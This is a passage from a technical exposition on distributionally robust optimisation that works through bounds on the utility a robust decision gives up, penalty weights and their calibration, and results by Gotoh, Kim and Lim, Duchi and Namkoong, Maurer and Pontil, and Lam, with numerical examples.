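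Gangwani and Sinha apply the comparison to a player who switches from a strategy s to the robust best response while the other players keep their strategies fixed.

Under mean-semideviation with γ = 0.5, option A has a robust value of 0.34 and the robust choice is B, at 0.35. Choosing B over A gives up 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 in empirical utility. A's penalty is 0.12, so the bound on this loss is 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06. The bound exceeds the loss by 0.01, which is also the amount by which B's robust value exceeds A's. In general, the slack in the second line equals the robust choice's robust value minus the comparator's.

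The sample determines every quantity in these inequalities. The third line is most useful before we know b, because it requires only the comparator's penalty. Once we know b, we can calculate the loss itself. Someone willing to lose at most 0.03 relative to A can set γ to 0.25 without solving the robust problem. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, no semideviation exceeds 0.25, so the loss is at most γ/4 for any data.

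The inequality also applies to balls around P if we set γ = 1 and use the ball's penalty as R. For a chi-square ball of radius r/K, the loss is at most √(2r) standard errors of the comparator's sample average. For a 1-Wasserstein ball of radius ε, the loss is at most ε times the comparator's steepest slope.

The bound is tight, meaning that no smaller multiple of γR(s) would work in every case. As B's sure payoff falls from 0.35 towards 0.34, B remains the robust choice and the loss rises towards 0.06, while the bound stays at 0.06 because it depends only on A. At exactly 0.34 the two options tie, and a decision maker who chooses B loses the full 0.06. Below 0.34, A becomes the robust choice and the loss drops to zero.

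The bound can also be far above the actual loss. Option F, which pays 0.5 over the whole sample but falls steeply at prices below −0.1, has a penalty of 0.6 under the 1-Wasserstein ball of radius 0.06. The robust choice is B, which gives up 0.15 of empirical utility relative to F, a quarter of the bound.

### What the loss buys

Let e be the empirical choice. Its empirical value is at least V(b), so the second line of the proof implies R(b) ≤ R(e). Choosing b instead of e lowers the penalty by at least 1/γ times the loss in empirical value. We can therefore read γ as the most empirical value that the decision maker will give up per unit of penalty removed. Moving from A to B removes 0.12 of penalty and gives up 0.05 of empirical value, or about 0.42 per unit, which is acceptable at γ = 0.5.

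Raising γ can only move the choice further in the same direction. Suppose b₁ is the robust choice at γ₁ and b₂ the robust choice at a larger weight γ₂. Each beats the other at its own weight:

V(b₁) − γ₁R(b₁) ≥ V(b₂) − γ₁R(b₂),

V(b₂) − γ₂R(b₂) ≥ V(b₁) − γ₂R(b₁).

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (γ₂ − γ₁)(R(b₁) − R(b₂)) ≥ 0, so the penalty of b₂ is no higher than that of b₁. By the first line, the empirical value of b₂ is no higher either. For any positive γ, the robust choice is also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other option has a higher empirical value without a higher penalty, or a lower penalty without a lower empirical value.

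Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat the penalty as a separate objective rather than a correction to the mean. They define *worst-case sensitivity* as the rate at which the worst-case expectation deteriorates when the ambiguity set starts to grow from P. For the mixture of the mean and CVaR, the robust value falls at this constant rate for every γ up to 1, so each robust choice is exactly Pareto-optimal between mean and sensitivity. For most balls, the rate changes as the radius grows, so the choices are only nearly Pareto-optimal.

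An option can have a lower sensitivity of one kind but a higher sensitivity of another. The setback option S pays 0.6 in four scenarios and −0.4 in the fifth, so its empirical value is 0.40, the same as A's. CVaR at α = 0.8, which leaves out the best scenario, is 0.30 for A and 0.35 for S. A decision maker who uses it therefore moves from A to S without losing any empirical value, but the semideviation rises from 0.12 to 0.16 and the lowest payoff falls from 0 to −0.4. A small empirical loss is thus weak evidence of a good trade-off until we know which spread the decision maker wanted to reduce.

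### Curvature makes the loss quadratic

The bound γR(s) is proportional to γ. When the options form a continuum and the empirical value has a rounded peak, the robust choice gives up much less empirical value than this bound for small γ.

Suppose the decision is a point in a convex set, and V is *strongly concave* with constant m, meaning that it curves downwards at least as sharply as the parabola −(m/2)x². A decision at distance d from the peak e then has an empirical value at least (m/2)d² below V(e). Suppose also that R is Lipschitz with constant L, so it changes by at most L per unit of distance between decisions. (The Lipschitz constant in the Wasserstein penalty measured how payoffs change between scenarios.) If b lies at distance d from e, the comparison inequality gives

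(m/2)d² ≤ V(e) − V(b) ≤ γ(R(e) − R(b)) ≤ γLd.

The two ends imply d ≤ 2γL/m. Substituting this into the right-hand side gives

V(e) − V(b) ≤ 2γ²L²/m.

Halving γ cuts this bound by three quarters. The assumption about R is mild. If no scenario's payoff changes by more than ℓ per unit change in the decision, the payoffs of e and b differ by at most ℓd in each scenario. Subadditivity and lower range dominance then limit the difference between their penalties to 2ℓd, so L is at most 2ℓ for any coherent measure.

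We can improve the constant if every scenario's payoff, not just the average payoff, is strongly concave with constant m. The robust value is then strongly concave too, because it is the lowest of several weighted averages that all curve at least this sharply. Since b is its peak, e falls short of the best robust value by at least (m/2)d², so the loss is at most γLd − (m/2)d². For any d, this is at most γ²L²/(2m), which is a quarter of the previous bound.

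Suppose an investor puts in an amount x, earns s per unit and bears a cost of ½x², where s is 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the five scenarios. The empirical value is 0.4x − ½x², which peaks at 0.08 when x = 0.4. The semideviation is 0.12x, so the robust choice is x = 0.4 − 0.12γ and the loss is ½(0.12γ)² = 0.0072γ². Here m = 1 and L = 0.12, so the sharper bound equals the loss. At γ = 0.5, the investor cuts the penalty by 15 per cent and gives up 2.25 per cent of the maximum empirical value.

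Curvature also changes how the loss depends on the sample size K. In a chi-square ball with r fixed, the weight on the standard deviation is √(2r/K). The linear bound therefore shrinks like 1/√K, and the quadratic bound like 1/K.

### Linear objectives and sudden switches

Mixed strategies have no such curvature. The empirical value of playing A with probability p and B otherwise is 0.35 + 0.05p, a straight line. With m = 0, the quadratic bound is infinite. The semideviation of the mixture is 0.12p, so its robust value is

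0.35 + (0.05 − 0.12γ)p.

When γ is below 5/12 (about 0.417), the bracket is positive and the best p is 1. Above 5/12 the best p is 0, and at exactly 5/12 every mixture is equally good. The decision maker therefore gives up no empirical utility below the threshold and 0.05 above it. The comparison bound at the threshold is 0.12 × 5/12 = 0.05, so the loss jumps from zero to its upper limit.

| γ | Loss, choosing between A and B | Bound, 0.12γ | Loss, choosing an investment | Bound, 0.048γ |
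|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.012 | 0.00007 | 0.0048 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.0012 | 0.0192 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.0018 | 0.0240 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.120 | 0.0072 | 0.0480 |

The switch can also end at a mixture of A and B. This happens if B is replaced with A's payoffs in reverse order, each lowered by 0.02. With weight p on A, the mixture's empirical value is 0.38 + 0.02p and its semideviation is 0.12 times |2p − 1|, which is zero at an even mixture. The robust choice is A alone until γ = 1/12 and the even mixture for every larger γ, at a loss of 0.01 in empirical value.

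These jumps occur because semideviation and CVaR are piecewise linear in p. With a curved penalty, the robust choice can change gradually, though often only after a threshold. For example, under the Wasserstein penalty for errors in the payoffs of A and B themselves, ε√(p² + (1 − p)²), the robust choice remains A alone up to ε = 0.05. It then starts to mix A and B, and at ε = 0.06 it loses about 0.007 in empirical utility.

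An inventory example in the 2025 paper by Gotoh and colleagues shows that the robust choice can equal the empirical choice over a large range of radii. A retailer orders stock before knowing demand, earns r for each unit sold, recovers q for each unit left over and pays s for each unit of unmet demand. One unit less of demand costs r − q if stock is left over, and one unit more costs s if stock has run out. Under a 1-Wasserstein ball, the sensitivity is the larger of these two numbers for every order between the lowest and highest observed demand. The robust choice therefore stays at the empirical choice throughout the range, and the retailer loses no empirical utility but gets no protection. Beyond that range, the order falls outside the observed demands, which Gotoh and colleagues call "not sensible". They conclude that this ball may suit the problem badly.

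The same paper suggests changing the problem when the robust choice gives up a lot of empirical utility. For example, a contract that lets the retailer return unsold stock raises q, which directly reduces the cost of low demand.

### Spread falls first, the mean second

The quadratic bound limits the loss but does not show how much protection the decision maker gets in return. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2018) answered this for smooth f-divergences in *Robust empirical optimization is almost the same as mean–variance optimization*. They found that a small amount of robustness always lowers the in-sample mean, but lowers the variance by an order of magnitude more, measured in powers of the robustness parameter rather than factors of ten.

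Their model allows every reweighting of the scenarios and charges each distribution a cost of 1/δ times its f-divergence from P. A larger δ makes extreme distributions cheaper and the decision maker more cautious. In utility form the resulting value is

V(x) − (δ/(2f″(1)))·Var(x) + terms that vanish faster than δ,

where f″(1) is the curvature of the divergence function at 1. Like the entropic measure, this rule is convex rather than coherent. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, note that with enough regularity it produces the same family of choices as a ball of varying radius, so the results carry over to the coherent version.

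The expansions need several assumptions. In every scenario the payoff must be strictly concave and twice continuously differentiable in the decision. The relevant moments must exist, the problem must have a maximiser, and f must be smooth near 1 with f″(1) > 0. No constraint may restrict the decision. For a single decision variable, let H be the average second derivative of the payoff at the empirical choice, which is negative, and let β be the covariance across scenarios between the payoff and its slope there. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A data-driven approach to beating SAA out-of-sample*, derive the change in the decision under P. The calibration paper states the matching changes in mean and variance for the true distribution, and the same Taylor expansion works under P:

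- the decision changes by δβ/(f″(1)H);
- the mean changes by δ²β²/(2f″(1)²H);
- the variance changes by 2δβ²/(f″(1)H).

Since H is negative, both the mean and the variance fall. The mean falls in proportion to δ² because its slope at the empirical choice is zero. The slope of the variance there is 2β, which is usually not zero, so the variance falls in proportion to δ. If β is zero, the variance does not fall to first order in δ.

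In the investment example, H = −1 and β = 0.032, and the chi-square distance has f″(1) = 1. At the empirical choice, the mean is 0.08 and the variance is 0.0128.

| δ | Fall in mean, expansion | Fall in mean, exact | Fall in variance, expansion | Fall in variance, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0064% | 0.0063% | 1.6% | 1.58% |
| 1 | 0.64% | 0.55% | 16% | 14.3% |

Dividing the second expansion by the third shows that the fall in the mean is δ/(4f″(1)) times the fall in variance. The comparison inequality, with variance as the penalty, bounds the fall in the mean at δ/(2f″(1)) times the fall in variance, so the actual loss is half the bound. Starting from the peak, removing the first unit of variance lowers the mean by almost nothing, removing the last unit lowers it by δ/(2f″(1)), and the average is halfway between.

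The pattern is similar in real data. Using 50 monthly returns on ten industry portfolios, Gotoh and colleagues estimated that raising δ to about 5 reduces the variance of utility substantially relative to the loss in its mean, and that each further reduction in variance then lowers the mean by more. In a logistic regression on breast cancer diagnoses, small values of δ also lowered the variance with little effect on the mean. These estimates are not purely in-sample, because the bootstrap makes each choice on resampled data and evaluates it on the original sample. They cover only two data sets, however, so a typical user's results may differ.

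A decision that reduces the variance of the payoff need not be smaller or look safer. In one of the calibration paper's examples, the payoff is −(s/a)x^(−a) − x with a > 0, which can be read as spending x on protection against random damage s, and the robust choice spends more than the empirical choice. A negative δ describes an optimist who expects a favourable distribution, and the 2021 paper on beating the sample average points out that the optimist's choice also has a lower in-sample mean than the empirical choice. The leading term of this loss depends on δ², so it is the same for δ and −δ, but a positive δ reduces the variance while a negative δ increases it.

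This pattern can fail when a constraint stops the empirical choice short of the peak, because the mean may still have a slope there and moving away can reduce utility at first order. Gotoh and colleagues note that the trade-off between mean and variance still holds under constraints but becomes either more or less efficient. Mixed strategies are an extreme case, because the requirement that probabilities be nonnegative keeps the choice at A until the penalty is strong enough to move it.

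### The price of robustness

The best-known account of how much a robust choice gives up, *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001), concerns a different problem, linear optimisation with uncertain data. The decision maker accepts a solution that is suboptimal for the nominal data so that it stays feasible and near-optimal when the data change. The price of robustness is the objective value given up. Older methods protected against every uncertain coefficient taking its worst value at once. To lower the price, Bertsimas and Sim introduced an adjustable budget Γ that sets the level of conservatism, and they protect each constraint against any Γ of its uncertain coefficients taking their worst values.

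Suppose a lorry can carry 100 kg, and a shipper has ten crates, each worth 1. Each crate has a nominal weight of 10 kg but may weigh anything from 9 to 11 kg. The shipper can load any fraction of a crate. If every crate has its nominal weight, the shipper can load them all, for a value of 10. With Γ = 3, the shipper must allow for three crates being 1 kg too heavy, so the best plan loads about 97.1 per cent of each crate and gives up 0.29 of that value. Full protection, with Γ = 10, gives up 0.91.

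The load is guaranteed to stay within the limit if at most Γ crates are overweight. If the weights vary independently and symmetrically, Bertsimas and Sim also bound the probability of an overload by exp(−Γ²/(2n)), where n is the number of uncertain coefficients, here the crate weights. For ten crates and Γ = 3, the bound is 64 per cent, which is weak. With 1,000 coefficients, setting Γ to about 77 lowers it to 5 per cent. The guarantee requires ranges for the coefficients rather than a sample of scenarios, and it covers a plan's feasibility, not its expected utility.

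It also gives no bound comparable to γR(s) on the empirical utility given up. The proof of the comparison inequality starts from the fact that the robust decision maker could have chosen the comparator but did not. In the lorry example, loading all ten crates violates the protected constraint, so the shipper could not have chosen it and the first line of the proof fails. The utility given up can then be out of proportion to the uncertainty. If the customer will pay only for a complete set of ten, guarding against a single overweight crate means giving up the entire value of 10.

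When the uncertain numbers appear only in the objective, the nominal plan remains feasible, so the inequality applies again. The method values each plan at its nominal value minus a penalty, which is the largest shortfall that Γ bad coefficients can cause. The price of robustness is at most the penalty on the nominal plan.

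## When the penalty raises true utility, and how heavy to make it

The robust choice gives up some empirical utility, which is only an estimate of true utility. Whether it also gives up true utility depends on how the penalties compare with the errors in the sample averages. Kuhn and colleagues report that statisticians and machine learning researchers began adding penalties because decisions based on the sample average did badly on new data. A penalty provably helps under some conditions, but when the problem is smooth and the sample is large, it helps very little and can do harm.

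### A penalty that covers the error

Write V(x) and μ(x) for the empirical and true values of option x, and suppose that every option satisfies

|V(x) − μ(x)| ≤ γR(x).

The robust value V(x) − γR(x) is then a valid lower bound on the true value of every option. For the robust choice b and any comparator s,

μ(b) ≥ V(b) − γR(b) ≥ V(s) − γR(s) ≥ μ(s) − 2γR(s).

The outer inequalities follow from the assumption, and the middle one holds because b has the highest robust value. The robust choice's true value therefore falls short of any comparator's by at most twice that comparator's weighted penalty.

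For the empirical choice e, the same assumption gives only

μ(e) ≥ μ(s) − γR(s) − γR(e).

The last term depends on e, and options with noisy averages are the most likely to rank first by luck. The bound for the robust choice contains only the comparator's penalty, so if one good option has little spread, the robust decision maker does nearly as well as that option, however noisy the others are. Option B, which always yields 0.35, has no penalty, so the robust choice is worth at least 0.35 under T.

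The assumption is hard to meet in a small sample. Under mean-semideviation with γ = 0.5, option A's weighted penalty is 0.06, while its average has a standard error of 0.14. A penalty of two standard errors would require γ = 2.36, but coherence allows at most 1.25 with five scenarios. So the guarantee does not justify the switch from A to B in the five-scenario table. For normally distributed payoffs, the semideviation is about 0.4 standard deviations, so a penalty of two standard errors requires γ ≈ 5/√K. A weight of 0.5 suits a sample of about 100.

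Option D carries a risk of a rare disaster that does not appear in the sample, so its sample average of 0.5 is 1.05 too high. Because its observed payoffs have no spread, the penalty is zero and no γ is large enough to correct the error.

### Penalising the sample variance

One way to make the penalty cover the error is to take it from a confidence bound. Hoeffding's inequality is no use for this, because it subtracts the same amount from every option with the same range of payoffs and so leaves the ranking unchanged. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, prove a bound that depends on each option's observed spread. In utility form, for N options with payoffs between 0 and 1, the following holds for all options at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

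μ(x) ≥ V(x) − √(2S²(x)·log(2N/δ)/K) − 7 log(2N/δ)/(3(K − 1)),

where S²(x) is the sample variance with K − 1 in the denominator.

Suppose A's five payoffs appear equally often in 1,000 scenarios, and set N = 2 and δ = 0.05. The bound subtracts 0.037 from A's average and 0.010 from B's, while Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 0.043 from both. The bound uses only the sample and the range of payoffs, so its last term allows for the possibility that an option that has paid the same 1,000 times may still have a rare bad outcome. This term is the same for every option and requires knowing the worst possible payoff.

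Dropping this common term leaves the rule that Maurer and Pontil call *sample variance penalisation*, which maximises V(x) − λS(x)/√K. In other words, it subtracts λ standard errors from each average. For a suitable λ, they show that with high probability the chosen option falls short of a comparator with true standard deviation σ by at most

√(32σ²L/K) + 22L/(K − 1),

where L grows with the logarithm of the number of options. If the best option has no variance, only the second term remains, and the shortfall is of order 1/K.

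They contrast this with the empirical choice in a two-option example. One option pays ½ for certain, and the other is a bet that pays 1 with probability ½ − ε and otherwise nothing. The empirical choice is the bet whenever the bet won more than half the time in the sample. With ε close to 1/√K, the probability of this does not shrink as K grows, so the loss is of order 1/√K.

The ε in this comparison shrinks as the sample grows. For any fixed ε, the chance of taking the bet under the empirical choice falls exponentially in K. Under a normal approximation, the largest expected loss over all ε is about 0.085/√K. The penalised rule with λ = 2.5 lowers this to about 0.0004/√K, which is over 200 times smaller but still of order 1/√K. To reduce the loss to order 1/K, λ must grow slowly with K.

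The penalty also has a cost that the example leaves out. If the bet is the better option, the penalised rule still rejects it until its average is 2.5 standard errors ahead. With 100 scenarios, the same approximation gives these figures:

| Bet's true value (the sure option pays 0.50) | Empirical choice picks the worse option | Expected loss | Penalised choice picks the worse option | Expected loss |
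|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.3% | 0.0023 | under 0.001% | under 0.00001 |
| 0.45 | 15.9% | 0.0079 | 0.02% | 0.00001 |
| 0.55 | 15.9% | 0.0079 | 93.3% | 0.0467 |
| 0.60 | 2.3% | 0.0023 | 69.1% | 0.0691 |

Someone who thinks the bet is as likely to be better as worse should therefore maximise the plain average. Maurer and Pontil acknowledge that their rule does worse when the better options have larger variances. They call this situation somewhat unnatural, but it is common in finance, where investments with higher expected returns usually vary more.

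Their own experiment used many more options, with 500 generated at random in each set. Each option had two equally likely losses. The mean losses were drawn uniformly between ¼ and ¾, and the standard deviations independently and uniformly between 0 and ¼. Over 10,000 such sets and sample sizes from 10 to 500, the penalised rule with λ = 2.5 selected clearly better options than the plain average. The advantage was consistent but small compared with the expected loss of the best options, which was about ¼.

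The number of options probably explains the result. On average, about 20 of the 500 have a mean within 0.02 of the top of the range, and about four of those have a standard deviation below 0.05. The penalised rule can choose one of these four and lose very little utility, while ranking by the plain average tends to favour whichever noisy option had the luckiest sample.

### Guarantees and experiments for the chi-square ball

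A chi-square ball of radius r/K subtracts √(2r) standard errors, so it can serve the same purpose. For N options whose payoffs span an interval of length M, the main theorem of Duchi and Namkoong implies that the robust choice satisfies

μ(b) ≥ μ(s) − 2√(2r·Var(s)/K) − 19Mr/(3K)

for every comparator s at once. In a large enough sample, this holds with probability at least 1 − 2(3N + 1)e^(−t) whenever r ≥ 9t and t ≥ log 12. The first deduction is twice the comparator's penalty, as in the simple argument, but with the true variance.

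The theorem's constants are large. For two options and 95 per cent confidence, r must be about 51, which means subtracting ten standard errors. If the comparator has a standard deviation of 0.3 and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the upper bound on the shortfall is 0.51 at K = 1,000 and 0.022 at K = 100,000. The theorem is therefore better evidence for how the shortfall shrinks as K grows than for which r to use.

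Duchi and Namkoong also construct a problem in which the robust choice does much better than the empirical one. The decision is a number θ between −1 and 1, and the scenario s is 0 with a small probability and otherwise equally likely to be −1 or 1. The payoff is |s| − |θ − s|. The best decision is θ = 0, whose payoff is always 0. A positive θ is a bet of size θ that wins if s = 1 and loses otherwise, so this is Maurer and Pontil's example with an adjustable stake. When s = 0 has probability 1/√K, the empirical choice has an expected loss of at least 1/√K with probability above 8 per cent for every K ≥ 20. With r = 3 log K, the robust choice has an expected loss of at most 45 log K/K with probability at least 1 − 4/K.

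The second figure is smaller than the first only when K exceeds about 330,000. In practice the robust choice does much better than its bound, because it moves away from θ = 0 only if the bet's average is more than √(6 log K) standard errors above zero, which is 5.3 standard errors at K = 100. Duchi and Namkoong describe the example as specially constructed.

Their simulation also favours the penalty by design. It has 50 decision variables, and the payoff is −½‖θ − v‖² minus a noise term that vanishes at θ = v. The best decision therefore has no variance. They ran 1,200 replications for each setting. At one noise level, the mean loss of true utility was 0.042 for the empirical choice and 0.0076 for the robust choice with 100 scenarios, and 0.0084 against practically zero with 500. (The design as described implies a loss of 0.25 for the empirical choice at K = 100, six times the reported figure,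 so the description or the table probably contains an error.)

The robust choice still errs at K = 100, probably because 100 scenarios are too few for 50 variables. In about half of such samples, some small change from v raises the payoff in every scenario, so it raises the average payoff however the scenarios are reweighted. With 500 scenarios this practically never happens.

The two experiments with real data are harder to interpret. In the first, Duchi and Namkoong predicted whether an HIV enzyme cuts a given protein, using 6,590 examples and 50,960 features. They trained on nine tenths of the data and tested on the rest, repeating this 50 times.

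| Radius parameter r | Test error, all cases | Test error, rare class | Test error, common class | Test loss being minimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (empirical choice) | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% | 0.171 |
| 100 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% | 0.176 |
| 10,000 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% | 0.303 |

The penalty lowered the error rate, mainly in the rare class. But both methods choose a model by its average logistic loss, a smooth stand-in for the error rate. On new data, that loss rose by 78 per cent at the largest radius shown, so the penalty reduced true utility if utility is minus the logistic loss. Duchi and Namkoong say they cannot explain why the error rate fell while the loss rose.

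In the second experiment, a classifier sorted 804,414 Reuters articles into four categories, training on a tenth of them at a time. Economics was the rarest category, and at r = 100,000 the share of its articles that the classifier found rose from 67.6 to 76.8 per cent. Precision, the share of assigned labels that were correct, fell from 89.0 to 86.6 per cent for economics but rose from 92.7 to 94.2 per cent overall. The average logistic loss again increased. At r = 1,000,000, precision for economics fell to 74.8 per cent.

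These radii are far larger than sampling error can justify. In the first experiment, r = 10,000 puts a weight of about 1.8 on the standard deviation, whereas a penalty of two standard errors would need a weight of 0.026. The gains on rare classes are better evidence that a heavy penalty protects cases that count for little in an average than that it corrects for noise.

### Why the sample average is hard to beat

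Lam (2021) proves in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* that no penalty of this kind improves on the sample average when the problem is smooth and the sample is large. The earlier investment example, in which an amount x pays sx − ½x², shows why. If s has true mean m and standard deviation σ, the best amount is m, and any other amount x has a regret of ½(x − m)².

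The empirical choice is the sample mean of s. The payoff's standard deviation is proportional to x, so a penalty of c standard errors lowers the investment by about cσ/√K. Let Z be the error in the sample mean, measured in standard errors. The regrets are then

- empirical choice: σ²Z²/(2K);
- robust choice: σ²(Z − c)²/(2K) = σ²(Z² + c² − 2cZ)/(2K).

The robust choice adds c², which is always positive, and −2cZ, which is equally likely to be positive or negative for any given size of error. Its regret is therefore more variable than that of the empirical choice and, on average, 1 + c² times as high, or five times as high for a penalty of two standard errors.

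Lam shows that the same decomposition holds for any penalty weight that tends to zero. A weight that shrinks faster than 1/√K does not change the leading term of the regret, one that shrinks at exactly that rate adds the two extra terms, and one that shrinks more slowly gives a regret of higher order in K. In every case, someone who dislikes both larger and more variable regrets has no reason to prefer the robust choice. The theorem covers balls based on smooth f-divergences, 1-Wasserstein balls with suitable payoffs, ordinary regularisation, and versions with parametric or Bayesian models.

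Duchi and Namkoong reach a compatible result for their own method, an additional expected regret proportional to r/K. They also find an exception in correctly specified linear regression with normal errors. There, small changes in the coefficients do not change the spread of the payoff to first order, so the penalty neither helps nor hurts at that order.

Lam's theorem seems to contradict the long-established finding that ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, can lower the expected squared error. His explanation is that the gain is too small to appear in the leading term. In the investment example, let the weight on the standard deviation be k/K, and let κ be the skewness of s, which is positive if s has a long upper tail. The penalty then changes expected regret by approximately

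σ²(k² − κk)/(2K²).

The best k is κ/2, which lowers expected regret by a fraction κ²/(4K). An exponential distribution has κ = 2, so the reduction is 1 per cent with 100 scenarios. The penalty helps because a very high value in a sample inflates both the mean and the standard deviation, so the penalty cuts the investment most when the sample mean is too high.

If s has a long lower tail, κ and the best k are both negative, so the investor should add a bonus for spread. Gotoh and colleagues show in their 2021 paper that this pattern is general. The expected true utility of a decision based on K scenarios has two parts that depend on the robustness parameter δ. One is the utility of the decision an unlimited sample would give, which is flat at δ = 0 and falls in proportion to δ². The other is a loss from sampling noise, which changes in proportion to δ/K. Unless that change is zero, either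 a small positive δ or a small negative one does better than maximising the sample average. They call choosing with a negative δ *distributionally optimistic optimisation*.

The optimistic choice may have higher expected utility than the empirical choice, but it is provably always more sensitive to errors in the distribution. Anderson and Philpott (2022), in *Improving Sample Average Approximation Using Distributional Robustness*, study quadratic problems such as the investment example and also find that whether a little robustness helps depends on the true distribution and the kind of ambiguity set.

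Lam gives another reason to discount these gains. In a typical sample with exponential s, K = 100 and the best k, the penalty raises or lowers the regret by about 20 times the average gain. An expected-utility maximiser would still take the gain, but it would be very small, and getting it would require knowing the sign of κ.

### What decides between the two results

The impossibility theorem assumes that the decision responds smoothly to small changes in the data and that K is large relative to the number of decision variables. It allows constraints if those that bind at the true optimum also bind in the sample. The examples that favour a penalty violate at least one of these conditions. In the two-option problem, the choice jumps from one option to the other, and the gap between the options shrinks as the sample grows. The experiment with 500 options uses no more than 500 scenarios, and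 the HIV data have nearly eight features per observation.

For a fixed, finite list of options with a single best option, the disagreement disappears as K grows. The probability that the empirical choice is the best option tends to one, and the same is true of the robust choice if its weight tends to zero. Gotoh and colleagues reconcile their result for moderate samples with Lam's result for the limit in a similar way.

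A penalty is most likely to raise true utility when many options lie within sampling error of each other and some of the good ones have low spread. It is likely to lower true utility when the best option has high spread, or when the problem is smooth and the sample is large. The spreads can be estimated from the sample, but the sample alone is not enough to determine whether a high-spread option's lead is real. The case for a penalty therefore depends partly on prior knowledge of how spread and value are related in the problem.

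### Ways to set the weight

If the ambiguity set contains T with 95 per cent probability, then with at least that probability the robust value is a valid lower bound for every option at once. *Robust Sample Average Approximation* (2014) builds such sets from statistical hypothesis tests to give finite-sample guarantees and stabilise decisions. With a moderate sample, a small change in the data can greatly change the empirical choice.

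A ball that contains the whole of T is usually larger than the decision requires. Suppose a scenario can take 100 known values. By the standard chi-square test, a ball that contains T with 95 per cent probability needs 2r ≈ 123, so it subtracts 11 standard errors from every option. A lower bound on a single fixed option needs to subtract only 1.64 standard errors. Lam points out that a reweighting ball can never contain a continuous T, since it includes only the observed scenarios, but can still give a valid bound on the value of the chosen option. The excess can be worse with Wasserstein balls. When scenarios have d > 2 dimensions, the distance between P and T typically shrinks only like K^(−1/d), so halving the radius in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as much data.

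Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2019) avoid this with *Wasserstein profile inference*. They choose the smallest ball that contains, with a given probability, some distribution under which the truly best decision would be optimal. In the investment example, the best amount is the true mean of s. Shifting every scenario by the error in the sample mean makes that amount optimal, so the distance moved equals the size of the error. The radius for 95 per cent confidence is therefore 1.96σ/√K, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/√K even in many dimensions.

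The robust choice then invests an amount equal to the lower end of the usual confidence interval for the mean. By the regret formula above, its expected regret is nearly five times that of the empirical choice, so a radius with a clear statistical meaning can be a poor one for maximising expected utility.

*Cross-validation* chooses γ directly by performance. The decision maker repeatedly sets aside part of the sample, makes the robust choice from the rest with several values of γ, and keeps the γ that does best on the part set aside. This can detect large differences, but in the exponential example with 100 scenarios, even if the best weight were compared with zero on 100 fresh scenarios, the noise would be about 20 times the gain. Choosing the best of many values of γ also brings back the optimiser's curse.

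A different bias appears if the goal under T is a risk measure. Sadana and colleagues consider an insurer who uses the entropic measure and faces losses that average 2.4. At one level of risk aversion, the insurer should charge at least 3.27, but estimates from samples of 50 to 500 losses tend to be too low because the samples miss the extreme losses. A validation set understates the risk for the same reason, which can lead the insurer to choose the wrong radius. Sadana and colleagues fit a distribution with special attention to the tail, simulate samples from it to estimate the understatement, and correct the validation score. They found that choosing the radius without this correction can significantly increase the insurer's risk on new data. Plain expected utility doesn't have this problem, because the average on fresh data is unbiased for each decision.

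In their 2017 paper on calibration, Gotoh, Kim and Lim use resampling to estimate the mean and variance of utility on new data for a range of δ, and plot one against the other. The decision maker then picks a point on this frontier, typically where further reductions in variance start to lower the mean much more. In their examples, fixing a confidence level such as 90 per cent in advance could be very conservative, while choosing δ to maximise the estimated mean alone often gave too little robustness. The judgement that this is too little assumes that the decision maker cares about variance for its own sake, since someone who cares only about expected utility has no reason to want more robustness than the amount that maximises the mean.

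### How fast the weight should shrink

Gangwani and Sinha also bound the true utility that a player loses by switching to the robust best response while the other players keep their strategies fixed. One term of the bound is γB, where B is a number that the comparator's penalty is unlikely to exceed. They suggest scaling γ as 1/K, so that this term vanishes as the sample grows, and cite Duchi and Namkoong's variance regularisation as a precedent. Neither argument gives a reason to choose 1/K over other rates that also make the term vanish.

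With payoffs between 0 and 1, the semideviation never exceeds 0.25 and the mean minus CVaR never exceeds 1, so B can stay constant as K grows. In that case γB tends to zero whenever γ does, even as slowly as 1/log K.

The precedent in Duchi and Namkoong is for the radius of the ball, which shrinks like 1/K, while the weight on the standard deviation shrinks like 1/√K. The difference becomes large as data accumulate. Suppose larger samples repeat option A's five payoffs in equal proportions, and three rules all set γ = 0.5 for the semideviation at K = 100. The table gives A's weighted penalty in standard errors.

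| Rule for γ | K = 100 | K = 10,000 | K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 0.5 | 2.1 | 21 | 212 |
| 5/√K | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 50/K | 2.1 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The lower-bound guarantee requires the penalty to shrink at the same rate as the sampling error, and only the 1/√K rule does this. Under the 1/K rule the guarantee no longer holds, and the robust choice soon becomes almost the same as the empirical choice. This matters little in a smooth problem, where the weight that gives the small gain from skewness is also of order 1/K. But the 1/K rule is a poor one for someone who needs the robust value to remain a trustworthy lower bound.

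### Distrust of the data and a taste for safety

The constant rule is wrong if the penalty is there because the decision maker distrusts the sample. Suppose T gives A's five payoffs equal probability, so that A is worth 0.40. With γ fixed at 0.5, the decision maker values A at 0.34 and chooses B however large the sample becomes, losing 0.05 of expected utility each time. After a million scenarios, no reasonable doubt about T remains to justify this loss.

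The same behaviour can also reflect a lasting preference for safety. Someone may know the distribution exactly and still prefer a sure 0.35 to a gamble worth 0.40 on average. More data gives that person no reason to change, so γ should stay constant. This interpretation suits payoffs in money better than payoffs in utility, because penalising the spread of utilities under a known distribution departs from expected utility theory.

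Gangwani and Sinha treat risk sensitivity as a basic feature of players' preferences, and they object to distance-based balls because these mix preferences with statistical uncertainty. Their advice to scale γ as 1/K conflicts with this view, because a player's risk sensitivity would then fade as the sample grows.

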